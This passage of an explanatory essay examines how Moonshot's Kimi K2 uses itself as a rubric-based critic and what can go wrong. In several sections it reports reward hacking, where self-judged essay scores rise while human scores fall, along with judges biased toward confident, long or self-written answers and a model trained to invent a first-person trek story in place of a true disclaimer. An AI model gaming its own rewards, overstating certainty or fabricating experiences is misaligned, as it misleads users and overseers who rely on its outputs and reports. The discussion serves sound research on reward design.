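Moonshot reports a side effect of its rubrics in the same appendix. The critic may favour answers that sound confident, even on ambiguous or subjective questions, so K2 "may occasionally overstate certainty". Moonshot gives two causes but no measurement of the effect.

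One cause is the core rubric's preference for a single clear answer when the user expects a choice. In describing the side effect, Moonshot says the rubric rewards decisive answers to requests for explanations as well as recommendations. Many explanations have no single decisive version. An honest account of why a war began, for example, may have to include several causes and the disagreement between historians.

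The other cause is a rule that doesn't appear in the printed list. Moonshot writes that the prescriptive rules prohibit self-assessments, explicit disclaimers and hedging, and gives "I might be wrong" as an example. The printed rule on justification covers favourable self-assessments, but neither printed rule mentions disclaimers or hedges. The simplest explanation is that Moonshot used more prescriptive rubrics than it published. Alternatively, K2's critic may have applied the justification rule to any sentence in which an answer comments on itself. Moonshot writes that hedges are "often penalized", which would fit a critic with some freedom in applying the rules.

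This wider prohibition would count against answer B, which says "I can't be sure from the colour alone". Suppose the policy also wrote answer C, which gives the same advice as B but states as fact that the cause is too much water and leaves out the condition. Without a rule on hedging, the critic might rank B first, C second and A last, giving B an advantage of +0.5 and C an advantage of 0. With the rule, B and C could swap places, and training would then encourage C, which is worse for anyone whose soil is dry.

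Moonshot had a reason to distrust hedges. Like a compliment, "this may not be accurate" fits almost any answer and is easy to add, so the policy could learn to attach it to everything if a critic rewarded it as a sign of humility. Unlike praise for the question, however, a hedge gives the user information about the answer when the model uses it only where it is uncertain.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows how rewards for style can remove a true disclaimer. They asked Qwen3-30B-A3B when in its life it had felt most alive. Before rubric training, the model replied that it doesn't experience personal moments as humans do, and invited the user to talk about their own. The version trained on a style rubric, which treats any hint of artificiality as a serious failure, told a first-person story about a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. Huang and colleagues present this as a success in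 making the model sound more human. The question didn't ask for fiction, though the story might suit a user who wanted it. This is a single example the team chose, so it doesn't establish how often the training had this effect.

### Could a rubric reward calibrated uncertainty?

Answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Moonshot writes that future versions of its rubrics may handle calibrated uncertainty in more detail, but doesn't say how.

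For tasks with an answer key, the reward can be a formula. The policy gives a probability p that its answer is correct and receives 1 − (p − o)², where o is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. This is one form of the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. A policy that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 receives 0.91 when it is right and 0.51 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.79. If it always reports 1, it averages 0.70. The policy therefore gets the highest average reward by reporting its actual chance of being right. The formula can only be used when we can tell whether each answer was correct, so it can't score an essay or most advice.

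A judge could instead assess uncertainty by reading the answer. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) includes a judging scale with separate scores for correctness and necessity. An overconfident claim lowers the correctness score, and a caveat added only to sound thorough lowers the necessity score. On the basil question, answer C would lose points for correctness if the judge knew that yellow leaves can have other causes. Answer B's condition should not lose points for necessity, because removing it would weaken the advice, whereas "this may not be accurate" could be removed without weakening it.

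K2's critic could similarly distinguish caveats that name something the user can check from general apologies, which are easier to add to every answer. But the critic would still have to judge whether each caveat is true, and a policy could learn to invent conditions that sound specific. Moonshot's total prohibition avoids that difficulty, but it also forbids useful hedges.

Rubrics that a language model writes for each question don't guarantee honest answers either. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests generated rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence can't answer, where the honest response is to say so. In one medical example, the evidence contains no trials on preventing infection and no numerical probability of prevention. The generated rubric still scores an unsupported inference above an answer faithful to the evidence, so a policy trained on that rubric would learn to guess.

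### Rubrics that change during training

Moonshot describes the critic's judgement as changing during RL, but doesn't mention any change to the rubrics. A fixed prohibition, such as the one on opening with praise, stops affecting the ranking once all of K2's answers obey it, although Moonshot would still have to keep it in case the habit returned. A core rubric that favors brevity can keep affecting the ranking, because one of two answers is nearly always shorter. The pressure to be brief, or to sound decisive, can therefore continue long after K2's answers are brief or decisive enough, and only the other rubrics and the critic's own judgement limit it.

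RuACT, described in the previous section, refines checklist criteria that every answer already meets. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts criteria that no answer meets. For each prompt, the policy writes one group of answers from the prompt alone and another from the prompt and the rubric. If every answer in both groups meets a criterion, a language model makes it stricter. If no answer in either group meets it, the model relaxes it to something achievable. A judge then marks the answers again on the changed criteria.

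The method, CoCA, also trains the policy to meet criteria from the prompt alone when it can otherwise meet them only with the rubric in view. Across seven medical, scientific and psychological benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 61.9 with CoCA, against 59.4 with the method from *Rubrics as Rewards*, which keeps the criteria fixed. The larger Qwen3-8B averaged 66.4 and 64.0. These modest gains combine the effects of the changing rubric and the extra training, so we can't tell from them how much the changing rubric contributed. On one of the psychological benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored lower with CoCA than with fixed criteria.

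Zhang and colleagues warn that adding rubric criteria indiscriminately can make a policy's style drift. *AMARIS* (2026) limits such risks by dividing its rubrics into a fixed anchor set and an adaptive set that a language model revises during training. The paper's prompt tells that model that drastic changes can destabilise a policy that is learning well, and instructs it to keep the list of rubrics short and record lessons from each revision. The example in the prompt is a rubric for wit that led the policy to exploit sarcasm.

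A similar arrangement could suit K2, with Moonshot keeping the rule on opening praise fixed and revising the treatment of hedging as it saw the effects. Written revisions would also leave a record, unlike K2's private weighing of rubrics against its priors.

Automatic revision might not correct the tilt towards confidence, however. CoCA preserves the intent of each criterion when it rewrites the wording, so once every answer obeyed a rule against hedging, it would tighten the rule to catch subtler hedges. CARE is more likely to find the fault, because it compares the policy's answers with a reference answer and looks for differences in quality. If the reference answer to the basil question included the condition about dry soil, CARE could add a criterion for it. For K2's open-ended prompts, someone would first have to write reference answers that express doubt in the right places.

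## Can checkable tasks teach the critic to judge uncheckable ones?

Moonshot first trained K2 as a critic during SFT and kept training the critic throughout RL, a process the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) covers in one paragraph. During RL, K2 answers both verifiable and open-ended tasks, and Moonshot uses its answers to the verifiable ones to "continuously update the critic". Moonshot calls this transfer learning. The idea is that progress on checkable tasks improves the critic's judgement on uncheckable ones, and that the critic adjusts its standards "in lockstep with the policy's evolution".

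That paragraph makes two claims. The first is that the critic's judgements keep up as K2's answers change. The second is that learning to tell right solutions from wrong ones also makes the critic better at telling good stories from dull ones. Either could be true without the other, since a critic could follow every change in K2's maths and learn nothing about prose, or learn careful reading from maths early in the run and then fall behind as K2's answers change.

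Moonshot credits the whole framework with improvements in creative writing, complex reasoning, understanding what users want and grasping subtle language. It doesn't compare K2 with a version whose critic stayed fixed, or report the critic's accuracy before and after the updates.

The wording also fits two mechanisms. If the actor and critic share parameters, RL that makes K2 better at maths may also make it a better judge of maths without separate critic training, because a model that can solve a problem can often check someone else's solution. But Moonshot writes that it uses the rollouts to update the critic, which suggests the second mechanism, explicit training on judgements.

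### Building pairs from eight solutions

Moonshot doesn't publish a loss function, data format or update schedule for the critic, so the account below is a reconstruction of how the update could work, and the real method may differ.

Suppose K2 writes eight solutions to a maths problem, and checking them against the answer key shows that three are correct and five are wrong. Pairing each correct solution with each wrong one gives 3 × 5 = 15 pairs with a known winner. The critic reads the problem and one pair of solutions, without being told which is correct, and says which is better. Its judgment can then be checked against the answer key.

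Moonshot could train the critic on these pairs by imitation, raising the probability it assigns to the right verdict. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it would be 0.51 for a critic that assigns 60% and 0.11 for one that assigns 90%.

Another option is to run RL on the verdicts. The critic might judge the same pair eight times, with a reward of 1 for each right verdict and 0 for each wrong one. If six are right, the mean reward is 0.75, so the right verdicts have an advantage of +0.25 and the wrong ones −0.75. Under the objective K2 uses for its answers, with τ set to 1, the targets would make the right verdicts 1.28 times as likely and the wrong ones 0.47 times as likely. RL also lets the critic write out its reasoning before it decides, and rewards whatever reasoning leads to right verdicts.

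Showing each pair in both orders would double the 15 examples to 30, and the critic would gain nothing by favouring the solution it reads first. But the examples would still come from only eight marked solutions, so an error in one mark affects several examples. If the answer key marks a correct solution wrong, three of the 15 pairs are mislabelled. If a solution reaches the right number through faulty reasoning, five pairs train the critic to prefer it, perhaps over sound reasoning with an error in the last line.

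Problems that K2 always solves or always fails produce no pairs, because each pair needs one correct and one incorrect solution. If each solution is correct with probability p, the expected number of pairs from eight solutions is 56p(1 − p). The table shows how quickly this number falls as p approaches 1.

| Chance that a solution is correct | Expected pairs | Chance of getting no pairs |
|---|---|---|
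| 50% | 14 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 17% |
| 95% | 2.7 | 66% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 92% |

By the same arithmetic, a hard problem that K2 solves 5% of the time also yields 2.7 pairs on average. Moonshot filtered for problems of moderate difficulty, which helps, but it measured difficulty with the SFT model. K2 might solve a problem half the time at the start of RL and nearly always by the end. Unless Moonshot added harder problems during RL, the critic would have received fewer of these pairs as K2 improved.

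The eight solutions make 28 pairs, and the answer key can rank only the 15 that match one of the three correct solutions with one of the five wrong ones. The other 13 pairs have no label. A reader who preferred one correct solution to another would be responding to its clarity, length, tone or elegance, which are much of what the critic has to judge in an essay.

### Keeping up with the policy

A critic's accuracy can fall during RL even if the critic doesn't change. Suppose a critic recognises wrong solutions by their visible arithmetic slips and guesses when it sees none. If 80% of K2's wrong solutions contain such a slip early in RL, the critic will pick correctly in 90% of comparisons between a right solution and a wrong one: all of the 80% with a slip, and half of the other 20%. Training then removes most of the slips because they lower K2's reward. Once only 20% of wrong solutions contain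 one, the same critic is right 60% of the time, because it has to guess on the other 80%.

New pairs from the current policy can fix this because they contain the mistakes K2 makes now, and their marks don't depend on the critic. The preference data from SFT is no substitute, since Moonshot assembled it before RL began and K2's later answers may look quite different. On-policy rollouts therefore plausibly keep the critic current on checkable tasks.

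The claim that the updates keep the critic up to date with K2 is much weaker for essays, because new essays come without labels. Suppose K2 starts to end every story with a character looking out to sea. Its maths solutions won't show the habit, so no labelled pair will teach the critic that the ending has become a cliché. The updates keep the critic up to date with K2's maths and code, but only with the parts of its prose that have something in common with them.

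Checkable and uncheckable tasks may have a fair amount in common. For example, one of K2's printed rubrics forbids self-praise. Suppose that four of the five wrong solutions in the example end by calling themselves complete and rigorous, and one of the three correct solutions does. Only the wrong solution boasts in eight of the 15 pairs, and only the correct one does in one pair. The critic learns nothing about boasting from the other six. Overall, it would learn to discount the boast, and it could do the same when judging essays, where a closing boast reads much the same.

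Updating the critic can also change the reward for the same story, so the policy has to learn from a moving standard. The experiments in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoid this by freezing the judge and updating only the policy. They also keep the training data, optimiser and final evaluator the same between runs, so only the judge differs. A critic's effect is harder to isolate when it changes alongside the policy.

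Moonshot kept some models fixed while training another in a different setting. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes the successor to K2, which can split a job between several models, with an orchestrator that hands out subtasks and subagents that carry them out. Moonshot trained the orchestrator and kept the subagents fixed at earlier checkpoints, because training both together makes it unclear which one is responsible for a result and can make training unstable.

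On checkable tasks, labels show whether the critic's verdicts are correct. Essays and stories have no such labels, so if K2's new stories begin to beat its old ones, the writing may have improved or the critic's taste may have changed.

A developer could compromise by updating the critic only at intervals, for example every hundred steps, so that the policy learns from a stable standard between updates. The word "continuously" suggests that Moonshot updated K2's critic more often than that, but it doesn't specify how often.

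### What right and wrong can teach about taste

The case for transfer depends on how the critic decides that a maths solution is wrong. It might solve the problem itself and compare final answers. Training on pairs would then mainly improve its ability to solve maths problems, which RLVR already improves, and it couldn't judge a poem this way. It might instead read each solution line by line, looking for a step that doesn't follow or a condition the writer forgot. These reading skills also apply to argumentative essays and advice.

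A user might ask whether to repay a £5,000 loan a year early. The loan charges 6% interest a year, the whole sum is due at the end, and early repayment carries a £200 fee. One answer subtracts the fee from the £300 saved in interest, for a gain of £100. Another leaves out the fee. A critic trained on maths and code could well be better at spotting the omission, even though no answer key covers the question.

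Now suppose both answers get the sum right. One adds a lecture on thrift, and the other asks whether the user would still have savings for an emergency. Most people would probably prefer the question to the lecture, but training a critic on correct and incorrect maths solutions doesn't teach it that preference.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* lists helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning, factuality and safety among the preferences that Moonshot wants this training to instil. Training the critic on checkable tasks probably helps with some of these much more than others. Factuality and reasoning are close to what the checks measure. Helpfulness depends partly on being right and partly on understanding what someone needs. Creativity looks like the hardest case, because a correct/incorrect pair favours the solution that reaches the expected answer, while a good story often does something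 the reader didn't expect.

Moonshot uses "verifiable" broadly, which could narrow the gap between checkable and uncheckable tasks. Its verifiable tasks include complex instructions, faithfulness to a source and safety, where language models do some or all of the scoring. If the critic's updates included rollouts from these tasks, it would have seen pairs in which one answer respected a subtle requirement and the other didn't. Telling those answers apart resembles judging an essay more than checking a sum does. But the labels would come partly from another model's opinion, so the critic would be learning to agree with that model even when it was wrong. Moonshot refers to "objective performance signals" without saying which of its verifiable tasks supplied them.

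Some lessons from maths could also do harm. Suppose that all three correct solutions in the example and two of the five wrong ones sound confident, while the other three wrong ones hedge. In nine of the 15 pairs, a confident solution beats a hedging one, and in the other six both are confident. The critic would learn that confidence is a sign of quality. That may be a reasonable inference in maths, if K2 tends to hedge when it has gone wrong, but it is a poor guide to questions on which experts disagree.

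Moonshot reports that K2's critic may favour confident answers, and attributes this to its rubrics. Training the critic on checkable tasks could also contribute to this preference. Moonshot has published nothing that shows whether this happened. If it did, the rubric refinements Moonshot suggests would leave part of the cause in place.

K2's limit on answer length gives the critic another shortcut, because a maths solution cut off before its final answer will usually fail the check. The critic could often judge correctly just by preferring the finished solution. This would help it little in comparing essays, most of which are finished.

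### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

Even if practice on maths made the critic a more accurate judge of essays, K2's essays would improve only if more accurate judging led to better training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on medical and scientific questions with open-ended answers.

The researchers trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. The training judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It scored eight answers per question against a rubric specific to that question. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the finished policies on four tests. With two policies, two judges and four tests, each change to the judging method gave 16 comparisons.

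Zhang and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy by comparing their verdicts on answers from the training runs with a majority vote of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. So "accuracy" here means agreement with stronger models, and people might have disagreed with all of them.

The researchers replaced the judges' true/false verdicts on each criterion with scores from 0 to 10, and had the judge consider all the criteria in one call instead of making a separate call for each. They also varied whether the judge wrote a critique before its verdict, after it or not at all.

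| Judging method | Accuracy | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 10, with GPT-OSS-20B as judge | Lower than true/false in all 4 settings | Better in 7 of 8 comparisons |
| Scores from 0 to 10, with Qwen2.5-3B as judge | Higher than true/false in 3 of 4 settings | Better in 3 of 8 comparisons |
| All criteria in one call, both judges | Lower than separate calls in 7 of 8 settings | Better in 6 of 16 comparisons |
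| Critique after the verdict, both judges | Best of the three arrangements in 5 of 8 settings | Best in 12 of 16 comparisons |

In the experiments on separate calls and critiques, a judge's accuracy and its usefulness for training mostly rose or fell together. With 0–10 scores, however, GPT-OSS-20B became a less accurate judge but trained better policies. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B usually became more accurate, but the policies trained with it did better in fewer than half the comparisons.

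The differences are small. Across the eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B, switching to scores raised the policies' results by an average of 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gain was from 0.557 to 0.589, for Qwen3-1.7B on a test of research questions.

Zhang and colleagues' main explanation is that scores separate answers that true/false verdicts treat as equal. A rubric with four equally weighted criteria allows only five possible totals under true/false marking, so some of the eight answers must tie. Scores from 0 to 10 allow 41 totals. In the experiments, scoring reduced ties between answers in all eight settings. In seven of them, it also reduced the share of groups in which every answer got the same reward. The policy learns nothing from such a group, even if the judge was right about every criterion. Scoring also made repeated judgements of the same answer agree more often in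 seven settings.

K2's pairwise ranking already gives the answers in a group different rewards, unless the critic can declare ties. A coarse reward is therefore less likely to limit K2, and the critic's accuracy may matter more for K2 than it did for these policies, because any mistaken preference becomes a difference in reward.

The kind of mistake matters too. Suppose one judge errs at random on 20 of 100 pairs, and another errs on only ten, but always in favour of the answer that ends with a bold summary. The second judge is more accurate, but its errors all reward the same habit, which the policy can learn, while the first judge's errors largely cancel out over many prompts. Training the critic on maths pairs might not correct the bias towards bold summaries, since K2's maths solutions may never end with one.

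In the Alibaba writing experiment, too, the less accurate of the two judges trained the policy that scored higher on the team's own writing test. Neither experiment used a critic that learned during the run, but together they make it unsafe to assume that any gain in the K2 critic's accuracy on maths improved K2's essays.

### Testing for transfer

A direct test would compare K2's critic after SFT, its critic at the end of RL, and a critic from a run in which Moonshot left out the updates from verifiable tasks. Each would judge the same pairs of essays with known human preferences. If the critic from the end of RL agreed with the human readers more often than the other two, the skill would have transferred. The pairs should include essays K2 wrote late in RL, because a critic could judge older essays well and still miss patterns that appeared later in the policy's writing.

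Zhang and colleagues' work suggests a second test that needs no further training of the policy. They froze a policy, had it write several answers to each question, and let a judge choose the best one. The chosen answers scored higher than a single answer in all 32 settings. The average gain was 7.8 points with four answers per question and 17.2 points with 40. GPT-OSS-120B graded the chosen answers, so the gains show that the judges could find answers that this grader also rated higher.

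Moonshot could run the same procedure on stories. A frozen K2 would write 40 stories, and the original and updated critics would each choose one. Human readers would then compare the two choices without knowing which critic made them. Because the same policy wrote all the stories, any difference would come from the critic. Moonshot has published no test of either kind.

What Moonshot has measured is transfer between kinds of checkable task. When the Kimi Team trained K2.5 on visual tasks such as counting objects and reading charts, its scores on text-only tests rose as well:

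- from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge
- from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions
- from 56.7% to 58.9% on LongBench v2, a test of long documents

The tests compare the same model before and after visual training, and the team suggests that this training improved its handling of structured information. All three tests have right answers and measure how well the model answers questions rather than how well it judges answers, so they provide little evidence about whether skill at judging maths would carry over to judging fiction.

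A writing style learned on checkable tasks also appears to carry over to tasks outside the training set. In one experiment, the team trained K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons at length before answering, to use fewer tokens on mathematics and programming tasks alone. Its answers also became consistently shorter on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, with only a slight loss in accuracy. If the same happened to a critic, a preference for brevity or confidence might carry over to judging essays more easily than any understanding of what makes an essay good.

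### What the later Kimi models use

K2.5's training kept the division between checkable and open-ended tasks, but the Kimi Team described the judge in new terms. The team used rule-based rewards for tasks with verifiable solutions. For general tasks, it used Generative Reward Models (GRMs), which give detailed evaluations according to Kimi's own values. A generative reward model is usually a language model that writes out its assessment, whereas a conventional reward model only outputs a number.

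The team presents the GRMs as an extension of K2's self-critique reward with a wider scope. The GRMs evaluate chat, coding agents, search agents, and agents that produce finished items such as documents. The criteria include helpfulness, relevance to the context, the right amount of detail, the appearance of the model's output, and strict instruction following. To limit reward hacking, the team uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, so that the policy can't overfit to a single set of preferences.

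The team writes that it applies the GRMs "on top of verified reward signals". It gives no formula, so the following example is invented. Suppose K2.5 writes four fixes for a software bug, and two pass the tests. Each pass earns 1 point, and the GRM's quality score, from 0 to 1, counts for a fifth as much.

| Fix | Tests | Quality | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.6 |
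| B | pass | 0.5 | 1.1 | +0.5 |
| C | fail | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| D | fail | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

The tests decide most of the reward, and the GRM separates A from B, which test results alone can't do. If all four fixes passed, the GRM would provide the only signal. The policy learns correctness directly from the tests, so the GRM doesn't need to have learned it from them. Tasks with tests would no longer depend on the transfer that Moonshot claimed for K2's critic, though the reward for an essay would still come from the GRM alone.

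In its passage on GRMs, Moonshot doesn't say whether they compare answers in pairs, whether the GRM is K2.5 itself or a separate model, or whether rollouts from verifiable tasks update it. Elsewhere the team writes that the GRM "optimizes across heterogeneous traces", meaning a mixture of text-only and visual rollouts. This suggests that the GRM was trained on those rollouts in some way, but the labels are unknown. Moonshot may have kept K2's closed loop in K2.5 or replaced it.

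The team also generated complex visual puzzles and used K2 to judge the answers of its successor, K2.5. K2.5 came from a late checkpoint of K2's pre-training, so the two models are closely related, but the finished K2 at least stays fixed while K2.5 trains.

In July 2026 Moonshot released a larger model, K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) highlights RL in three domains (general, agentic and coding) and at several levels of reasoning effort, but doesn't explain how Moonshot rewarded open-ended answers. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, and then trained a single model to reproduce what they had learned.

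Splitting the work this way would complicate K2's closed loop. K2 trained on maths, code and essays in one joint RL stage, so the same policy wrote both the essays and the marked solutions. If a K3 teacher saw only tasks from its own domain, a critic for the general teacher could draw marked rollouts only from whatever checkable tasks that domain contained. Moonshot could also have trained its judges separately from the teachers, which would change the problem of keeping pace with a single policy.

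Other developers have taken similar approaches. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when it built R1-Zero. For DeepSeek-V4, it reports a generative reward model for hard-to-verify tasks, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). GLM-5's written criteria for chat and role-play data include creativity, expressiveness and consistency over long conversations. The survey groups both models with K2 as systems whose developers have often documented their use of rubrics only in part.

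## What goes wrong when a model grades itself?

K2's critic is K2 itself or a copy of it, so the writer of an answer and its judge have had largely the same training. The judge is therefore likely to make the same mistakes as the writer. Researchers had been testing versions of self-judging for more than two years when Moonshot released K2 in July 2025.

### From a frozen judge to one that trains itself

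Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022 as a way to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful answers. A language model criticised and revised answers according to written principles, and Anthropic used its feedback to train a reward model. That reward model stayed fixed while Anthropic used it to train the policy with RL. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues argue that a frozen reward model holds the policy back because the reward model cannot improve beyond what its original training data allowed.

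Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, used one model to both write and grade answers. They trained Llama 2 70B, Meta's open-weight model, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, which they built from human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of 5 three times. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%.

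The model also became a better judge, mostly because of judging examples that came from people. It agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs without those examples and 78.7% with them, and two rounds of self-training added only three more points. The model's answers improved less in mathematics and reasoning than in most other subjects, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the seed prompts, which included few reasoning tasks.

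Six months later, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) described an attempt to train the judge as well. In a third role, as meta-judge, the model compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. After correcting for answer length, four rounds of training raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller Meta model, from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for the same procedure without a meta-judge.

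The judge improved far less than the policy. On 170 fixed pairs of answers, it agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time before training and 57.4% after four rounds, where guessing would score 50%. The meta-judge favoured the judgement that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second, so the judge learned to score generously. Its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from very good ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they write that the meta-judge's bias towards whichever judgement came first hindered progress in the third.

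K2's critic ranks answers instead of scoring them, so it can't give most of them top scores. It can still be biased towards whichever answer it reads first. When two judgements gave the same score, the meta-judge chose the one it read first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second.

*SERL* (2025) is closer in form to K2's loop, but it has no tasks with checkable answers. One model writes several answers and compares them in pairs. Each answer's reward is its win rate, and each verdict's reward depends on whether it agrees with the overall ranking. That second reward doesn't penalise a consistent bias. If a judge always preferred the longer of two answers, it would rank them by length, and every verdict would agree with the ranking and earn the full reward. If K2's critic were trained on marked maths solutions, the same habit would lower its reward whenever the longer solution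 was wrong.

### A preference for its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to choose between their own summary of a news article and one by another model or a person, without telling them who had written which. All three favoured their own. The researchers could detect this without knowing which summary was better, because if two models agreed about quality, their preferences for their own summaries would add up to 100%. If GPT-4 gives its own summary 70% against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 60% against GPT-4's, the total is 130%. The total was above 100% for every pair of models in the study.

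The models could also often tell which summaries were theirs. GPT-4 picked out its own with 73.5% accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 articles. The better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text. When the researchers swapped the labels showing who had written each summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled with their own name on one of the two sets of articles. This suggests that recognition causes some of the preference, but the effect didn't clearly appear on the other set, and the researchers don't claim to have proved the cause.

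Some of a model's preference for its own text is justified, since a strong model often does write the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates this from harmful self-preference, where a model chooses its own answer even though it is objectively worse. Models that performed a task well also judged it accurately, and much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate. Harmful self-preference remained, mainly on questions that the judge itself answered badly. Stronger models gave bad answers less often but favoured them more strongly when they did. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

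These experiments compare a model's text with text from another source. K2's critic compares two answers that K2 wrote, so a general preference for K2's text favors both equally. The bias can affect the result only through features that differ between the answers.

One such feature may be how typical each answer is. Suppose K2 usually opens a story with the weather, but a high sampling temperature produces one story that opens in the middle of an argument. If the critic favours familiar text, the unusual story is at a disadvantage against three familiar ones, and training would make K2's openings more alike. That would reduce the variety Moonshot wanted from the high temperature. The two studies support the idea that models favour familiar text, but neither tested pairs from a single model, so they don't show that the effect is strong enough to narrow K2's style.

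### Errors that the author and the judge share

Training can make a mistake worse when the model and its judge share it. Suppose a model wrongly believes that honey is safe for an eight-month-old baby. A parent asks, and three of the model's four answers say yes, while the fourth correctly says to wait until the child is one. A judge with the same false belief ranks the correct answer last. With win rates as rewards, that answer gets an advantage of −0.5, and the model becomes less likely to give the correct advice. A judge that knew the fact would have given the same answer +0.5.

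An outside judge is also wrong about some facts, but probably not exactly the same ones as the policy. If each were wrong about one fact in ten, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only one fact in a hundred. Real language models train on much of the same text, so their errors overlap more than this. When a model grades itself, the errors overlap completely, except for those it missed while writing but notices when reading.

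The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists correlated errors among the risks that grow as rewards rest on less independent evidence. If errors were shared, we would expect harmful self-preference on questions that the judge itself gets wrong. Such self-preference is indirect evidence of shared errors, though, because a judge could also favour a bad answer for its familiar style.

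K2's answer keys can correct a false belief in a maths problem or a program, but they don't cover the honey question. Moonshot's faithfulness judge can't help either, because it would have no document to check the answer against. A rubric can help if it contains the missing fact. With the criterion "advises against honey before the age of one", the judge only has to check whether the answer does so. K2's published rubrics cover manner and relevance and contain no such facts, so the critic has to rely on its own knowledge.

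### Scores that rise while the writing doesn't

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's scores for its own essay revisions with human scores. The study started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The same model acted as judge and author. It commented on each essay and scored it out of 10 against a rubric, then rewrote it in response, for five rounds. Three human annotators graded each version with the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

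When GPT-3.5 both revised the essays and judged them, its scores for the original essays were similar to the human annotators' scores. Its scores then rose well above theirs and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. The rubric covered grammar, depth, detail and style, but the model and human scores kept rising together only for grammar, which has the clearest rules. GPT-4 also scored its own essays too high, but by less, and the human scores for its later essays rose.

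Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they run on the same model. But when the researchers had GPT-3.5 grade each essay separately, without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's and humans' scores also stopped being statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. So sharing a model wasn't enough to produce the drift over five rounds, because the author and judge also had to share a history.

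K2's critic doesn't write suggestions to the actor in a long conversation, so in that respect it resembles the separate grader. But Pan and colleagues kept the model's parameters fixed. In RL, thousands of updates carry the effect of earlier verdicts into the policy, and into the critic too if the two share parameters. It is unknown whether these updates act like a shared conversation, but because of them, five rounds of harmless grading by a fixed model can't rule out drift over a full training run.

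### Length, layout and a sure tone

Yuan and colleagues found that their model's answers grew to 2.3 times their original length over two rounds of self-training. They list this as a limitation because judges tend to give longer answers higher scores, and note that they hadn't established whether reward hacking could occur in their set-up.

The Meta-Rewarding researchers countered the growth in answer length by treating answers with similar scores as equally good. Suppose the best of seven answers averages 4.6 and the worst 3.6. At the setting they used in the last round, the shortest answer scoring at least 4.2 becomes the winner of the training pair, and the longest answer scoring at most 4.0 becomes the loser. Answers in the fourth round averaged 2,003 characters with this rule and 2,212 without it.

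Outside judges can have a length bias too. In the version without a meta-judge, turning off the length rule in the fourth round raised the raw win rate, as judged by GPT-4, an outside model, from 35.4% to 36.1%, but the win rate corrected for length fell from 35.5% to 34.7%. With self-judging, the bias itself may also grow, as the meta-judge's bias toward high scores did in a single round. A frozen outside judge's preferences don't change, though they can still mislead the policy for the whole run.

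Layout can get worse too. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from a medical experiment in which someone with no doctor nearby asks in French whether tetanus boosters are due every five or ten years, and whether theirs can wait. One answer has 15 numbered sections, a table, three summaries and a "final answer". Its last sentence invites the user to give their country or town, which meets a criterion worth eight points because the advice varies by country. A much shorter answer doesn't ask for the location and also loses six points for giving one country's rule as if it were general. On the three criteria that the paper prints for this case, the long answer gets full marks and the shorter one gets nothing. Ye and colleagues present the case as an improvement, and the long answer is more accurate, but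 a worried reader would have to search it for the advice.

The effect on tone is harder to determine. If the judge shares the writer's error, a confident statement of that error looks justified and a hedge looks unnecessary, so shared errors and a preference for confidence reinforce each other. This could add to the bias towards confidence that Moonshot attributes to K2's rubrics.

### Qwen3-32B as its own medical examiner

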